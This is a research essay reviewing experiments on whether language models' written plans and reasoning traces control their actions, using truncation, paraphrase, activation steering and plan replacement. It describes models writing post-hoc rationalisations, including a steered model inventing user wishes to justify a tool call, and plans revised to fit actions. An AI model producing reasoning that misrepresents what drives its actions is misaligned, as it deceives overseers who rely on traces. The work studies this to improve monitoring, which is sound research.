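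To avoid this, Oota and colleagues instruct their model judge to compare an agent's later actions with the revised plan if the agent explicitly revises it. This is fairer to the booking model, but it makes a high score easier to get. When the enforcing software let agents revise the remaining plan after each step, all three models completed 100% of their planned steps on ALFWorld but solved only 55–66% of the tasks. If a plan can change after every step, the agent may be revising it to fit its actions rather than using it to choose them.

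No scoring rule can fully solve this problem, because a good revision and drift can produce the same log. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the agent would have kept to the plan in a run that didn't happen, one where the flights were available. Researchers can get part of the answer by supplying altered plans, as Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did with programming agents in *From Plan to Action*.

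### Training for agreement

Cai and colleagues began with a clearer mistake, in which a phone-operating model would write that it was going to tap a visible + button and then launch an app instead. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, can make this worse. If the action is wrong, the whole response gets a low score, so training makes the correct plan less likely along with the incorrect action. But rewarding agreement directly lets the model earn the reward by changing a good plan to fit a bad action.

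Cai and colleagues' method, PACT, finds responses in which the plan matches a known correct action but the model's action doesn't. It trains the model to prefer the correct action after the same reasoning, and it does not penalize the words of the plan. Cai and colleagues compared the result with a baseline trained from the same model on the same examples, but without these two additions.

On 23 phone screens, the baseline wrote a valid plan and then launched an incompatible app. In a test on these screens, each model received the screen, the instructions and the baseline's original reasoning, and produced only the action. With the plan held fixed, the baseline chose the correct action on 13 of the 23 screens, and the PACT model did so on all 23.

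The baseline's score is surprising because it had failed on all 23 screens before and was now continuing its own words without random sampling. When two actions are almost equally likely, small numerical differences between runs can change which one the model picks, and many of the original errors may have been such cases. Cai and colleagues also chose screens on which the baseline had failed, so its score could not get worse.

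I don't think the result shows that the PACT model's plans control its actions. The experiment kept the plan the same and changed the model, so it measured only the first term in the formula for control. The plan was correct on every screen, and the prompt included an instruction for the current step, so a model could have scored 23 out of 23 by following the instruction and ignoring the plan.

Some evidence suggests that following the plan wasn't necessary. Another version of the model, which had learned to prefer correct actions whether or not its plans were correct, chose the right action on 22 of the 23 screens. But its actions matched its plans on only 78.5% of 8,444 screens in the same setting, compared with 86.4% for the baseline. Testing for control would mean giving these models a different plausible plan, such as opening the search bar, and checking whether they carried it out.

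PACT also increased agreement in a harder setting without step-by-step instructions, from 83.7% for the baseline to 89.7%. These percentages exclude responses that the program couldn't classify, which were more common with PACT. As a share of all 8,444 screens, agreement rose less, from 81.5% to 83.4%. The PACT model completed 80 of 116 interactive phone tasks, compared with 70 for the baseline, so the training was useful regardless of how it affected the plan's control over actions.

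Developers can train for agreement, so a high rate of agreement may partly result from that training. The training might make the action depend more on the plan. It might also make both depend more reliably on the screen, or teach the model to write plans that describe actions it was going to take anyway.

### An earlier common cause

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word of reasoning. The intermediate results, called activations, are lists of numbers that remain available at every later step. If the activations already favour a Sunday booking, they could lead the model to write a Sunday plan and, separately, to book a Sunday flight. The plan would then predict the booking without causing it.

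Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early states in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to respond directly or call a tool, such as a weather service. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict this decision from a model's activations just before it began reasoning.

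AUROC measures the probe's accuracy as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen tool case above a randomly chosen case without a tool. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Its accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The predictions from before the reasoning agreed with those from the end more than 80% of the time, so some decisions may have changed along the way.

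A probe can read a state that has no effect on the action, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried changing the state. They averaged the activations from cases in which the model called a tool (μ₊) and from cases in which it didn't (μ₋). They then used the difference to shift the model's activations *h* at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

Activation steering with a positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the original decision, using 100 questions for each direction.

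| | Stopped a tool call | Caused a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, When2Call questions | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen, BFCL questions | 26% | 53% |
| GLM, When2Call questions | 11% | 21% |
| GLM, BFCL questions | 58% | 79% |

The range in the abstract is 7–79%. As a control, the researchers steered the models with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed. The effect therefore depended on the steering direction, not just on disturbing the activations.

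When steering changed the decision, the reasoning often changed to support the new one. In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool on the When2Call questions. In 53 of these, they classified Qwen as having invented facts or user wishes to support the call. Both models were told which response had been steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their classifications. When steering stopped a tool call, the reasoning more often became longer and more hesitant, or changed direction partway through.

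These results make a common cause plausible, since something in the activations affects both the reasoning and the action. Someone who read only the steered trace would see a reason for setting the volume and an action that fits it, but no sign of the steering.

### An early leaning can act through the text

An early inclination might affect the action only by affecting what the model writes. The visitor may be inclined to fly on Sunday before she opens her diary, write "Sunday" because of that inclination, and later catch the Sunday flight because she read the entry. A probe could predict her flight from the inclination, and changing the inclination would change the flight, but so would changing the diary entry. A probe can therefore predict an action early, and steering can change it, even when the written plan completely controls the action.

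Even in "Baby Shark", steering may have led Qwen to write that it should set the volume to 100, and that sentence may have led to the tool call. Calling the reasoning a rationalisation assumes that it played no part in the decision. One way to check is to give the unsteered model the same reasoning and see whether it still calls the tool.

The timing of the steering is a further difficulty. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, including the reasoning and the tool call. The flips therefore show that this direction affects behaviour, but not that the model's state before it wrote its first word had already determined what it would do.

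Qwen's results with reasoning turned off suggest that steering worked partly through the reasoning text. On the When2Call questions, the strongest steering stopped 18% of tool calls without reasoning and 49% with it. It caused tool calls in 29% of cases without reasoning and 62% with it. The gaps on the other questions were smaller but in the same direction. If the reasoning were only a commentary on a decision already made, we might expect steering to work about equally well without it. However, responses with reasoning were also longer, which gave the steering more steps at which to act, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

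Other studies differ on how early decisions form. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision was barely predictable from its activations during the first three-quarters of its reasoning (AUROC 0.64–0.68, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the text). At the end of the reasoning, the AUROC from activations jumped to 0.976. The paper warns that activations at the end may contain information copied from the reasoning itself, so accurate prediction there is not evidence of an earlier decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted one reasoning model's answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them. Either the probes detected something that didn't drive the answers, or the steering method was too weak.

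An early decision can also be reasonable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points out that some prompts are clear enough to settle the matter at once. For example, if the visitor asks for the Sunday evening flight by number, the model has little left to decide. The paper nevertheless concludes that the reasoning in the safety decisions it studied was largely justification after the fact.

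*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compares models that reason before choosing an action with models that choose first and explain afterwards. An explanation written after the action can't have influenced it, however well the two agree. Reasoning written before the action can influence it, but doesn't necessarily do so.

Editing the plan can help separate these possibilities because it leaves the activations for the prompt unchanged. If the model books Monday after someone changes its plan to Monday, the early leaning towards Sunday was not enough to determine the booking. If it still books Sunday, the leaning may have affected the booking without going through the plan, or the model may have corrected a plan that didn't fit.

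## Truncating and paraphrasing the trace

The simplest edits to a trace are to cut it short, replace it with meaningless filler or reword it. A program can make these edits to thousands of traces without anyone having to write a new plan. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedures that most later work adapts.

Suppose the booking model writes four sentences before it acts: "She is free from six. The last Sunday flight leaves at nine. She can reach the airport by eight. I will book the Sunday evening flight." To truncate this trace, a researcher keeps the first two sentences, adds the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, and makes the model book at once. If it books the same flight, it didn't need the last two sentences.

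For the filler test, the researcher replaces all four sentences with dots. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it acts, whatever its words. If dots helped as much as the sentences, the benefit would come from the trace's length rather than its content.

In the paraphrase test, the last sentence might become "The flight on Sunday evening is the one to book". If the model now books something else, the original wording had an effect that its meaning doesn't explain. Training could in principle lead a model to encode information in its choice of words, where a human reader would miss it.

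### The original experiments

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and cut each trace off after each sentence in turn. They compared the model's answer at each cut with its answer after the full trace. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

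A trace can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, but its answers were more sensitive to truncation than on any other set except algebra.

For the filler test, Lanham and colleagues used strings of dots of various lengths, up to that of the longest trace for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any set and fell slightly on some, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain why reasoning helps. However, the model had probably seen few such strings in training, so it might be able to use extra computation while writing ordinary sentences but not while reading dots.

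Some later researchers use filler for a different purpose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Because the replacement is so short, this test is nearly the same as deleting the trace and can't show whether length matters.

Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the opening sentences of a trace without seeing the question, so that it couldn't introduce a better answer. The original model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. They didn't paraphrase the ending because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and the model would repeat it after any accurate rewording. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the question sets, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. However, they compared overall accuracy, not individual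 answers, so newly correct answers could have offset newly wrong ones.

Another test changed the meaning of the trace. A second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

On seven of the eight question sets, the 175-billion-parameter model depended on its traces less than a 13-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test on addition, dependence fell as models got larger and as the sums got easier. This is probably because a model needs a trace less when it can already answer the question without one.

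Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found further support for this by asking models the same questions in eight languages and changing one word of each trace to its opposite. Among factual questions that a model had answered validly in both English and Yoruba, the edit changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On questions that required calculation or logic, the counts were much closer, at 73 and 40. The models know less in Yoruba, so they have to rely more on what they have written. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were valid, so the comparison covers a selected group of questions.

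The same model may therefore depend on its written plan in one task, such as combining three timetables, and ignore it in another.

### Early commitment

The traces in Lanham and colleagues' study averaged four sentences, while current reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped such models after every sentence and made them answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the trace in only 32% of cases, and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

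The 32% seems to exclude brief changes of answer. Datta and colleagues also report results with a smoothing rule, which accepts a new answer only if it persists for several sentences. Weighted by the number of questions in each task, their results average about 31% with this rule and 37% without it.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the choice never changed from the one the model made with no reasoning. The ranges cover four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort, without smoothing.

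| Task | What the model produces | Choice never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric problems | An answer | 8.0–31.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | An answer | 50.3–67.9% |
| Searching documents | A search query | 53.5–88.4% |
| Tool selection | A choice of tool | 87.3–99.0% |

The last two tasks are closer to acting on a plan, although the researchers didn't run the searches. Tool choices were almost always settled before the model wrote anything, which fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that a probe can predict tool calls before the reasoning starts. Some of these choices may have been easy.

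*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also studies a decision about what to do, namely whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The researchers kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of a trace and sampled eight responses from each version. They scored disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the fraction of responses that were refusals. The score is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. With the first 20% of the trace, the average score was below 0.2. If every prompt had the same split, a score of 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the responses to each prompt made the same choice.

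Low disagreement at each cut doesn't quite show that the decision stayed the same, because a model could refuse consistently after 20% of its reasoning and comply consistently after 60%. Such changes seem to have been uncommon, though. When the researchers turned reasoning off entirely, the majority decision stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type.

Early commitment also occurs in traces that the model needed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied answers to maths, logic and science questions. They kept only traces where the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and where reasoning added at least 0.5 to the probability of the correct answer. They measured the model's confidence after each sentence and called the largest rise the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6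 times the second largest and came 43–68% of the way through the trace, depending on the questions. For a Gemma model, it came only 13–23% of the way through.

Not all truncation results on maths show early commitment. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, took problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved and kept only part of each trace. The model still solved over 90% of them with the first three-quarters of the trace, about three-quarters with the first half, and nearly half with the first quarter. Han and colleagues conclude that the later steps contribute little. I think the model depended on them more than that, since it failed on about a quarter of the problems without the second half of the trace.

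None of these experiments follows an agent through a series of actions, so they are weak evidence about whether a plan still matters ten steps later.

### Missing information

Truncation can change an action just by removing a fact. Suppose it removes the sentence about when the visitor can reach the airport, and the booking model then books a flight that is too early. The error shows that the model needed that fact, but not that its plan guided the booking.

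Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, demonstrate the problem by adding one sentence that gives away the answer and leaving the rest of the trace unchanged. The trace's score on a truncation test ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where they put the sentence. Every version contained the answer, but most of the cuts removed the sentence when it came late in the trace and kept it when it came early.

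The problem gets worse when developers train a model to score well on such a test. Yu and colleagues trained copies of a small Gemma model on puzzles. A copy rewarded only for correct answers wrote traces averaging 1,890 tokens. Two copies also rewarded for sensitivity to truncation, each with a different version of that reward, averaged 350 and 316 tokens. On unfamiliar puzzles, both scored 34.2%, while the copy rewarded only for correct answers scored 41.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that these two copies learned to put little useful information in their traces, which made their answers closer to guesses and therefore easier to change.

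Their alternative is to shuffle the steps of a trace and leave the text of each step alone. The score is

*F* = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled order)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer. A high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. Training with this reward produced traces of 1,762 tokens and an accuracy of 46.8% on the unfamiliar puzzles.

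Shuffling avoids the loss of facts, but it is a poor test of a plan. "I will book the Sunday evening flight" means the same at the top of a trace as at the bottom, so a model could follow it completely and still score near zero. Shuffling would be more informative for a plan whose steps must happen in order.

### Token limits

Researchers can also truncate traces by accident. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. Reasoning seemed to help in Jo's first full run, where the model recommended walking 45–95% of the time with reasoning, depending on the system prompt, and 85–100% of the time without it.

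The token limit was 1,024 at first. Jo read the 35 reasoning runs that contained no recommendation and found that 31 had reached the limit mid-reasoning. These had counted as runs in which the model didn't recommend walking. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no run was cut off, and the rate of walking recommendations with reasoning rose to 85–100%.

The same error could make a plan's control over an action look weaker than it is. If researchers change the booking model's plan to Monday, the model may spend several hundred extra tokens on the mismatch with its earlier reasoning. Some runs will then reach the token limit before the model books anything. If the researchers count these as runs without a Monday booking, they will underestimate control. They should report unfinished runs separately and check whether they are more common with one plan than the other.

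### Before and after the commitment point

A plan can completely control a model's choice even when the commitment point is early. If the booking model writes "I will book the Sunday evening flight" in its first sentence and then books whichever flight that sentence names, its choice will be fixed after one sentence. A truncation study would correctly find that nearly all the trace came after the decision, but the sentence containing the plan came before it.

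The text before the boundary clearly mattered in Scalena and colleagues' experiment. They took gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard maths problems and changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%.

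The text after the boundary could still affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the numbers in it, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs, perhaps because it sometimes copied an altered number from near the end. They call this part of the trace "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer, but truncation shows only that the model didn't need it.

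A test of control has to change the text, not just remove it. Suppose the two booking models from the earlier example would usually book Sunday even without a plan, because the visitor's request suggests Sunday. These invented figures show how often each model books Sunday.

| | No plan | Sunday plan | Monday plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 90% | 85% |

Control is 0.70 for Model 1 and 0.05 for Model 2, but cutting the trace before the Sunday plan doesn't change what either model does, so truncation alone would suggest that the plan has no influence on either. Truncation can't detect the influence of a plan that agrees with what the model would do anyway, even if the model would closely follow a different plan.

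Researchers can make truncation more useful by cutting just before and just after the sentence that interests them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* does this where the text switches between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Only 15–34% of traces contained such a switch, and 71–92% of the switches had no significant effect on how often the model refused. Some could hardly have had one, because if a model would already comply in 98% of runs, a sentence that switches back towards compliance can add at most two percentage points. When a switch did have a significant effect, the decision moved in the direction of the text in 87–98% of cases, as it would if the text controlled the decision.

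### Reading a paraphrase result

If the booking model still books Sunday after a researcher rewords its Sunday plan, the plan's meaning may be guiding the booking, or the model may be ignoring the plan. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual rule that a faithful trace should lead to the same answer after a paraphrase. A model that never used its trace would get a perfect score under that rule alone.

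The paraphrase test therefore needs a second edit to the original sentence, which changes the meaning but keeps the wording as similar as possible. For the booking model, this could mean changing "Sunday evening" to "Monday morning". The results of the two edits can combine in four ways.

| | New plan: action changes to match | New plan: action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase: action stays the same** | The plan's content controls the action | No sign that the plan controls the action |
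| **Paraphrase: action changes** | Content matters, but so does wording, or the paraphrase changed the meaning | Wording matters and content doesn't, or the paraphrase changed the meaning |

Only the top left cell supports the claim that the plan's content controls the action. The top right cell is weaker evidence against control if the model corrected a plan that didn't fit its earlier reasoning. The table omits cases where a new plan changes the action to one the plan doesn't describe. Model 3, for example, asks the visitor what she prefers.

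The bottom row is hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the paraphrases preserve the reasoning. Resck and colleagues' paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as the one-word mistakes did. They concluded that the paraphrases had substantially altered the reasoning, and treated them as another way of damaging it. The problem appears even in an example printed by Lanham and colleagues. The original trace compares light with sound and ends by choosing option C, but the paraphrase ends by saying that the two differ in many ways and never mentions an option. A paraphrase of the booking trace that dropped the last sentence in this way would delete the plan.

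Smaller changes can also alter a plan's meaning. "I will probably book the Sunday evening flight" is a weaker commitment than the original, and "I will book the last flight on Sunday" might refer to a different plane. For a short plan, a researcher can check for such changes by showing people both versions and asking what each commits the model to do.

Random variation between runs can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. If a model books Sunday in 90% of runs and Monday in 10%, two runs from the same text will book different days 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Researchers should therefore rerun the original trace as often as the paraphrase and compare the booking rates, rather than attribute every changed booking to the wording.

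A good result on one of these tests does not reliably predict good results on the others. Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one of four tests (truncation, filler, inserted mistakes or paraphrase), then measured their scores on the other three. Those scores improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another.

Lanham and colleagues' results show how much the second edit adds. Paraphrasing had little effect on accuracy on almost all of their question sets, so it barely distinguished between the sets. Inserting mistakes did distinguish between them, changing roughly half of the answers to the algebra problems but only about 7% of the answers on the easiest science questions, averaged over the mistake's position in the trace.

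## Replacing the plan with a different one

The most direct way to test whether a model follows its written plan is to replace it with a different one and see which plan the model carries out. Researchers do this by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning, moving reasoning from one case into another, or replacing the whole trace with their own text. Each method changes something besides the plan, so each needs its own controls.

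Inserting a sentence leaves the earlier reasoning in place. A neutral sentence, which names no flight, controls for the interruption. A supporting sentence, which names the flight the model already favours, supplies the other half of the formula for control, because the inserted sentence then names B in one run and A in the other, and the rest is the same. All these sentences have to be inserted at the same point in the trace.

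A transplant gives the model one customer's request followed by reasoning that it wrote for another. The borrowed text reads naturally, but it brings in the other customer's facts as well as the plan. If it includes "she is free on Monday", that fact, rather than the plan, may be why the model books Monday. As a control, researchers use pairs in which the request and the reasoning support the same flight, with the reasoning cut off at the same place. They also need to know how often the model would pick the other customer's flight without any borrowed reasoning.

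Overwriting the whole trace is easy to repeat thousands of times because the same text can go into every run. However, it removes the model's own reasoning, and that loss might change the booking regardless of the new text's content. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length gives some idea of how much the loss matters. A finer control is to keep the model's own trace and change only the words that state the conclusion.

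### Moves on a grid

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the model gpt-oss-20b has to cross a small grid to a goal, collecting a key and unlocking a door on the way. At each step it receives the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, writes a trace of typically about 1,500 tokens, and moves left, right, up or down. The researchers measured its preference partway through a trace by cutting the trace at that point, adding a fixed ending that required an immediate move, and recording the probability of each of the four moves.

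The experiment used 396 mismatched pairs. Each combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning trace from another decision, which had ended in a different move. Depending on how much of the trace was used, the model assigned a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move from the trace's original decision and 0.13–0.17 to the move from the prompt's original decision.

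The comparison is clearest at the 90% cut. In the control pairs, where prompt and reasoning agreed, the reasoning's move had a mean probability of 0.97, leaving 0.03 for the other three moves together. In the mismatched pairs, the transplanted reasoning's move had a mean probability of 0.67. If the control pairs are typical of prompts with their own reasoning, the transplant raised that move's probability from at most 0.03 to 0.67, an increase of at least 0.64. This is close to the control of 0.70 in the invented example of Model 1.

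The result for the 10% cut is harder to understand. Over the first tenth of a trace, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 under the correct prompt, so it is odd that the same amount of reasoning did better under the wrong one. Perhaps the pairs included many moves to the right, which the model favoured from the start. In decisions that ended with a move to the right, that move had a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. Running each prompt with no reasoning would help to settle this.

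The transplants also gave the model false information about its own situation. The layout of the grid never changed, so the cases differed in where the model stood, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. A model that accepted another case's description of these things might choose the foreign move because it made sense in that case. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases, and changed it to the intended one in 1.0%.

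The inserted sentences avoid most of this problem because they leave the model's own description of the grid in place. The rival sentence began with a statement about double-checking, followed by "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is" and the model's second most probable move. The table shows how often that move became the most probable one in the 201 cases of the main analysis. Confidence means the probability, at the cut, of the move the model made in its original run.

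| Confidence at the cut | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

The last figure seems to be 25 cases out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little under half to a little over three-quarters. The neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cuts, and the supporting sentence raised the favourite's mean probability from 0.76 to 0.99. Naming a move therefore had a much larger effect than interrupting the model, and it shifted the model towards that move.

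In all of these trials, the researchers made the model choose its move right at the cut. The rival sentence introduces a second look at the grid, which the model would have gone on to take in an ordinary run. Here it had no chance to notice that the sentence was wrong and correct it. The switch rates therefore measure how strongly a sentence affects the next choice. They probably overstate how often it would change the move at the end of a full trace, since a model that keeps writing may ignore text it would not have written.

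In ordinary runs, the model announced its move too late for the announcement to have settled it. Of 1,276 decisions, 753 had a clear announcement, and in all but one of these the forced choice had already stopped changing, with a median gap of 523 tokens. Earlier text may have settled the move, because the traces typically first mentioned a move as an option 30% of the way through, while the preference settled at 49%. Even so, the inserted sentences show that text can overturn a strong preference it did not help create.

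Editing activations worked much less well than editing text. The researchers could predict fairly well how decided the model was from its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. But steering those activations produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random edit of equal size. Replacing them all with activations from another case produced it in 20.8%. Better-placed edits might work more often, so this is weak evidence that the decision exists only in the text.

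### Overwriting a driver's reasoning

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* applies whole-trace replacement to a model that drives a car using camera images. In the navigation task, the car is underground and has to find, for example, the way out of a car park. The model describes the scene, states a decision and then outputs it. The researchers replaced every trace, whatever the camera showed, with the same few sentences, which describe a right-turn exit sign and end with a decision to turn right. The model's navigation score (F1, where 100% is perfect) fell from 72.1% to 11.8%.

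A second edit kept the model's own description of each scene and reversed only the direction words. In one example, the altered trace includes a left-turn sign for the lift, followed by a decision to turn right. The score fell to 16.8%.

The text clearly mattered a great deal, but accuracy is the wrong measure of control. A car would score badly if it always turned right, if it stopped, or if it turned at random. To measure control, we would need to know how often the car made the turn named in the new text, which the results don't include.

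The example of the second edit is evidence against the conclusion the paper draws from it, that the model follows the reasoning in its trace and isn't just matching words. The reasons in the example still favour a left turn and only the conclusion is to turn right, so a model that followed the reasons would have turned left and kept its score. The model may have learned to copy the decision, since the answers in its training data repeat the decision in the trace. If so, the stated plan still determines the action, but this doesn't show that the reasons behind the plan had any influence.

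The same methods had little effect on a second task, in which the model plots a path towards a target such as a parked car. Replacing the trace with a fixed one increased the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and reversing the direction words increased it to 1.88 metres. Some of these traces had few direction words to reverse, but that doesn't explain why replacing the whole trace also had little effect.

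Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length had a similar effect. The log-probability of the correct navigation decision fell by 1.81, making that decision about six times less likely. The log-probability of the path fell by only 0.09, making it about 9% less likely. The model seems to have relied largely on the text for its navigation decisions and largely on the image for its paths.

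Training can change this dependence without changing accuracy much. Another version of the model was trained on examples, half of which gave the decision first and the explanation afterwards. When it reasoned first, it scored 71.7% on navigation, almost the same as the original, but padding lowered the log-probability of its correct decisions by only 0.31.

### Answers that ignore the new text

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate text into an answer. In one task, the model ticks items on a marking scheme, and the ticks add up to a score. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions that imply a verdict on a claim, writes a query that tests a statement against a table, or lists the values of a program's variables before giving the output. When the researchers edited one of these texts, they could use the rule to work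 out which answer should follow.

The table shows how often two of the largest models gave the answer their own text implied, and how often they gave the answer the edited text implied.

| | Qwen3-235B, own text | Qwen3-235B, edited text | Llama-3.1-70B, own text | Llama-3.1-70B, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme | 83% | 83% | 70% | 77% |
| Questions about a claim | 45% | 12% | 81% | 74% |
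| Table query | 66% | 77% | 47% | 64% |
| Program trace | 74% | 17% | 60% | 47% |

On program traces, Qwen's answers agreed with its own text in 74% of cases but followed the edited traces in only 17%, so average control was at most 0.17. The models answered immediately after the edited text, so written corrections don't explain the low rate.

Somov and colleagues suggest that a strong model can work out a short program's output from the code and so doesn't need the trace. Results from other Qwen models fit this explanation. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the largest, agreement on program traces rose from 55% to 74%, while the share of edits the models followed fell from 35% to 17%. A marking scheme is different because the score is the sum of its items.

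Some answers may have failed to match because the models applied the rule badly. To check, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applied the rule for them, so the models only had to pass it the text. With the tool, in most cases, fewer than 3% of answers matched the original text but stopped matching once the text was edited. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier failure came from errors in applying the rule, although they still think that models bypassed the program traces.

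The tool is weaker evidence than it looks because it makes the final decision for the model. Once the model has copied the edited text into the tool, the right answer follows automatically, so a model could improve whether it had been ignoring the text or misapplying the rule. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the main table and the discussion of the tool give different gaps without the tool for one model's fact-checking (0.41 and 0.63, respectively).

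Models were generally more likely to follow edits that introduced an error into the text than edits that corrected one. If they had ignored edits mainly because the edits were wrong, we would expect them to follow corrections more often. But the researchers could correct text only where a model had already made an error, and those cases were probably harder.

In Khanzadeh's experiment, the model had time to correct an edit. The agent, based on GPT-4o, answered general knowledge, science and mathematics questions, and the edit always contradicted the first step of its reasoning. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the contradiction was serious and another model judged the new answer nearly identical to the old one. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

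These numbers may not be reliable. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but the overall violation rate of 76.7% comes from only 30 traces. The separate rates can't come from the same 30, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 science questions and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 general knowledge questions, which makes at least 35 in total. The separate rates presumably come from a larger set, but then it is unclear why the overall rate doesn't.

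The design also favoured unchanged answers. An edit to the first step leaves the agent the rest of the trace to recover, and for general knowledge, longer traces went with more similar answers. The agent could also remember many of the facts it needed. In mathematics, where an answer depends more on the working, the average change in meaning was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for general knowledge and 0.03 for science. The results are good evidence that a false first step often fails to change a familiar answer, but much weaker evidence about a plan written just before an action.

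### Plans that come from someone else

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues changed plans that were meant to guide whole runs. Their agents repaired software with SWE-agent, a program whose instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers removed, added and reordered phases. They also ran the agents with no plan, and with a reminder of the standard plan every five steps. They tested four models on two benchmarks, for a total of 21,120 runs.

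They scored each run on three measures and combined them:

coverage = planned phases that occur ÷ planned phases

order = largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order ÷ planned phases

fidelity = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase)

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent can return to an earlier phase without lowering its score. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases, in order and with nothing extra. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is 0.63.

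An agent can score high on compliance even if the plan had no effect on it. In one version of the plan, the researchers put patching before reproduction. An agent that kept to the old order would still score 0.75 for order, because three of the four phases would be in the right place. The model Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them, and it scored 0.75 for order on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the others. Its overall compliance on the bugs it fixed was still 0.84.

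Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini also kept reproducing bugs when the plan omitted that phase, though less consistently than with no plan. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 rarely reproduced bugs under the shortened plan, with fidelity of 0.95–0.98. But they mostly skipped reproduction without a plan too, so their high fidelity is weak evidence that the shortened plan controlled them.

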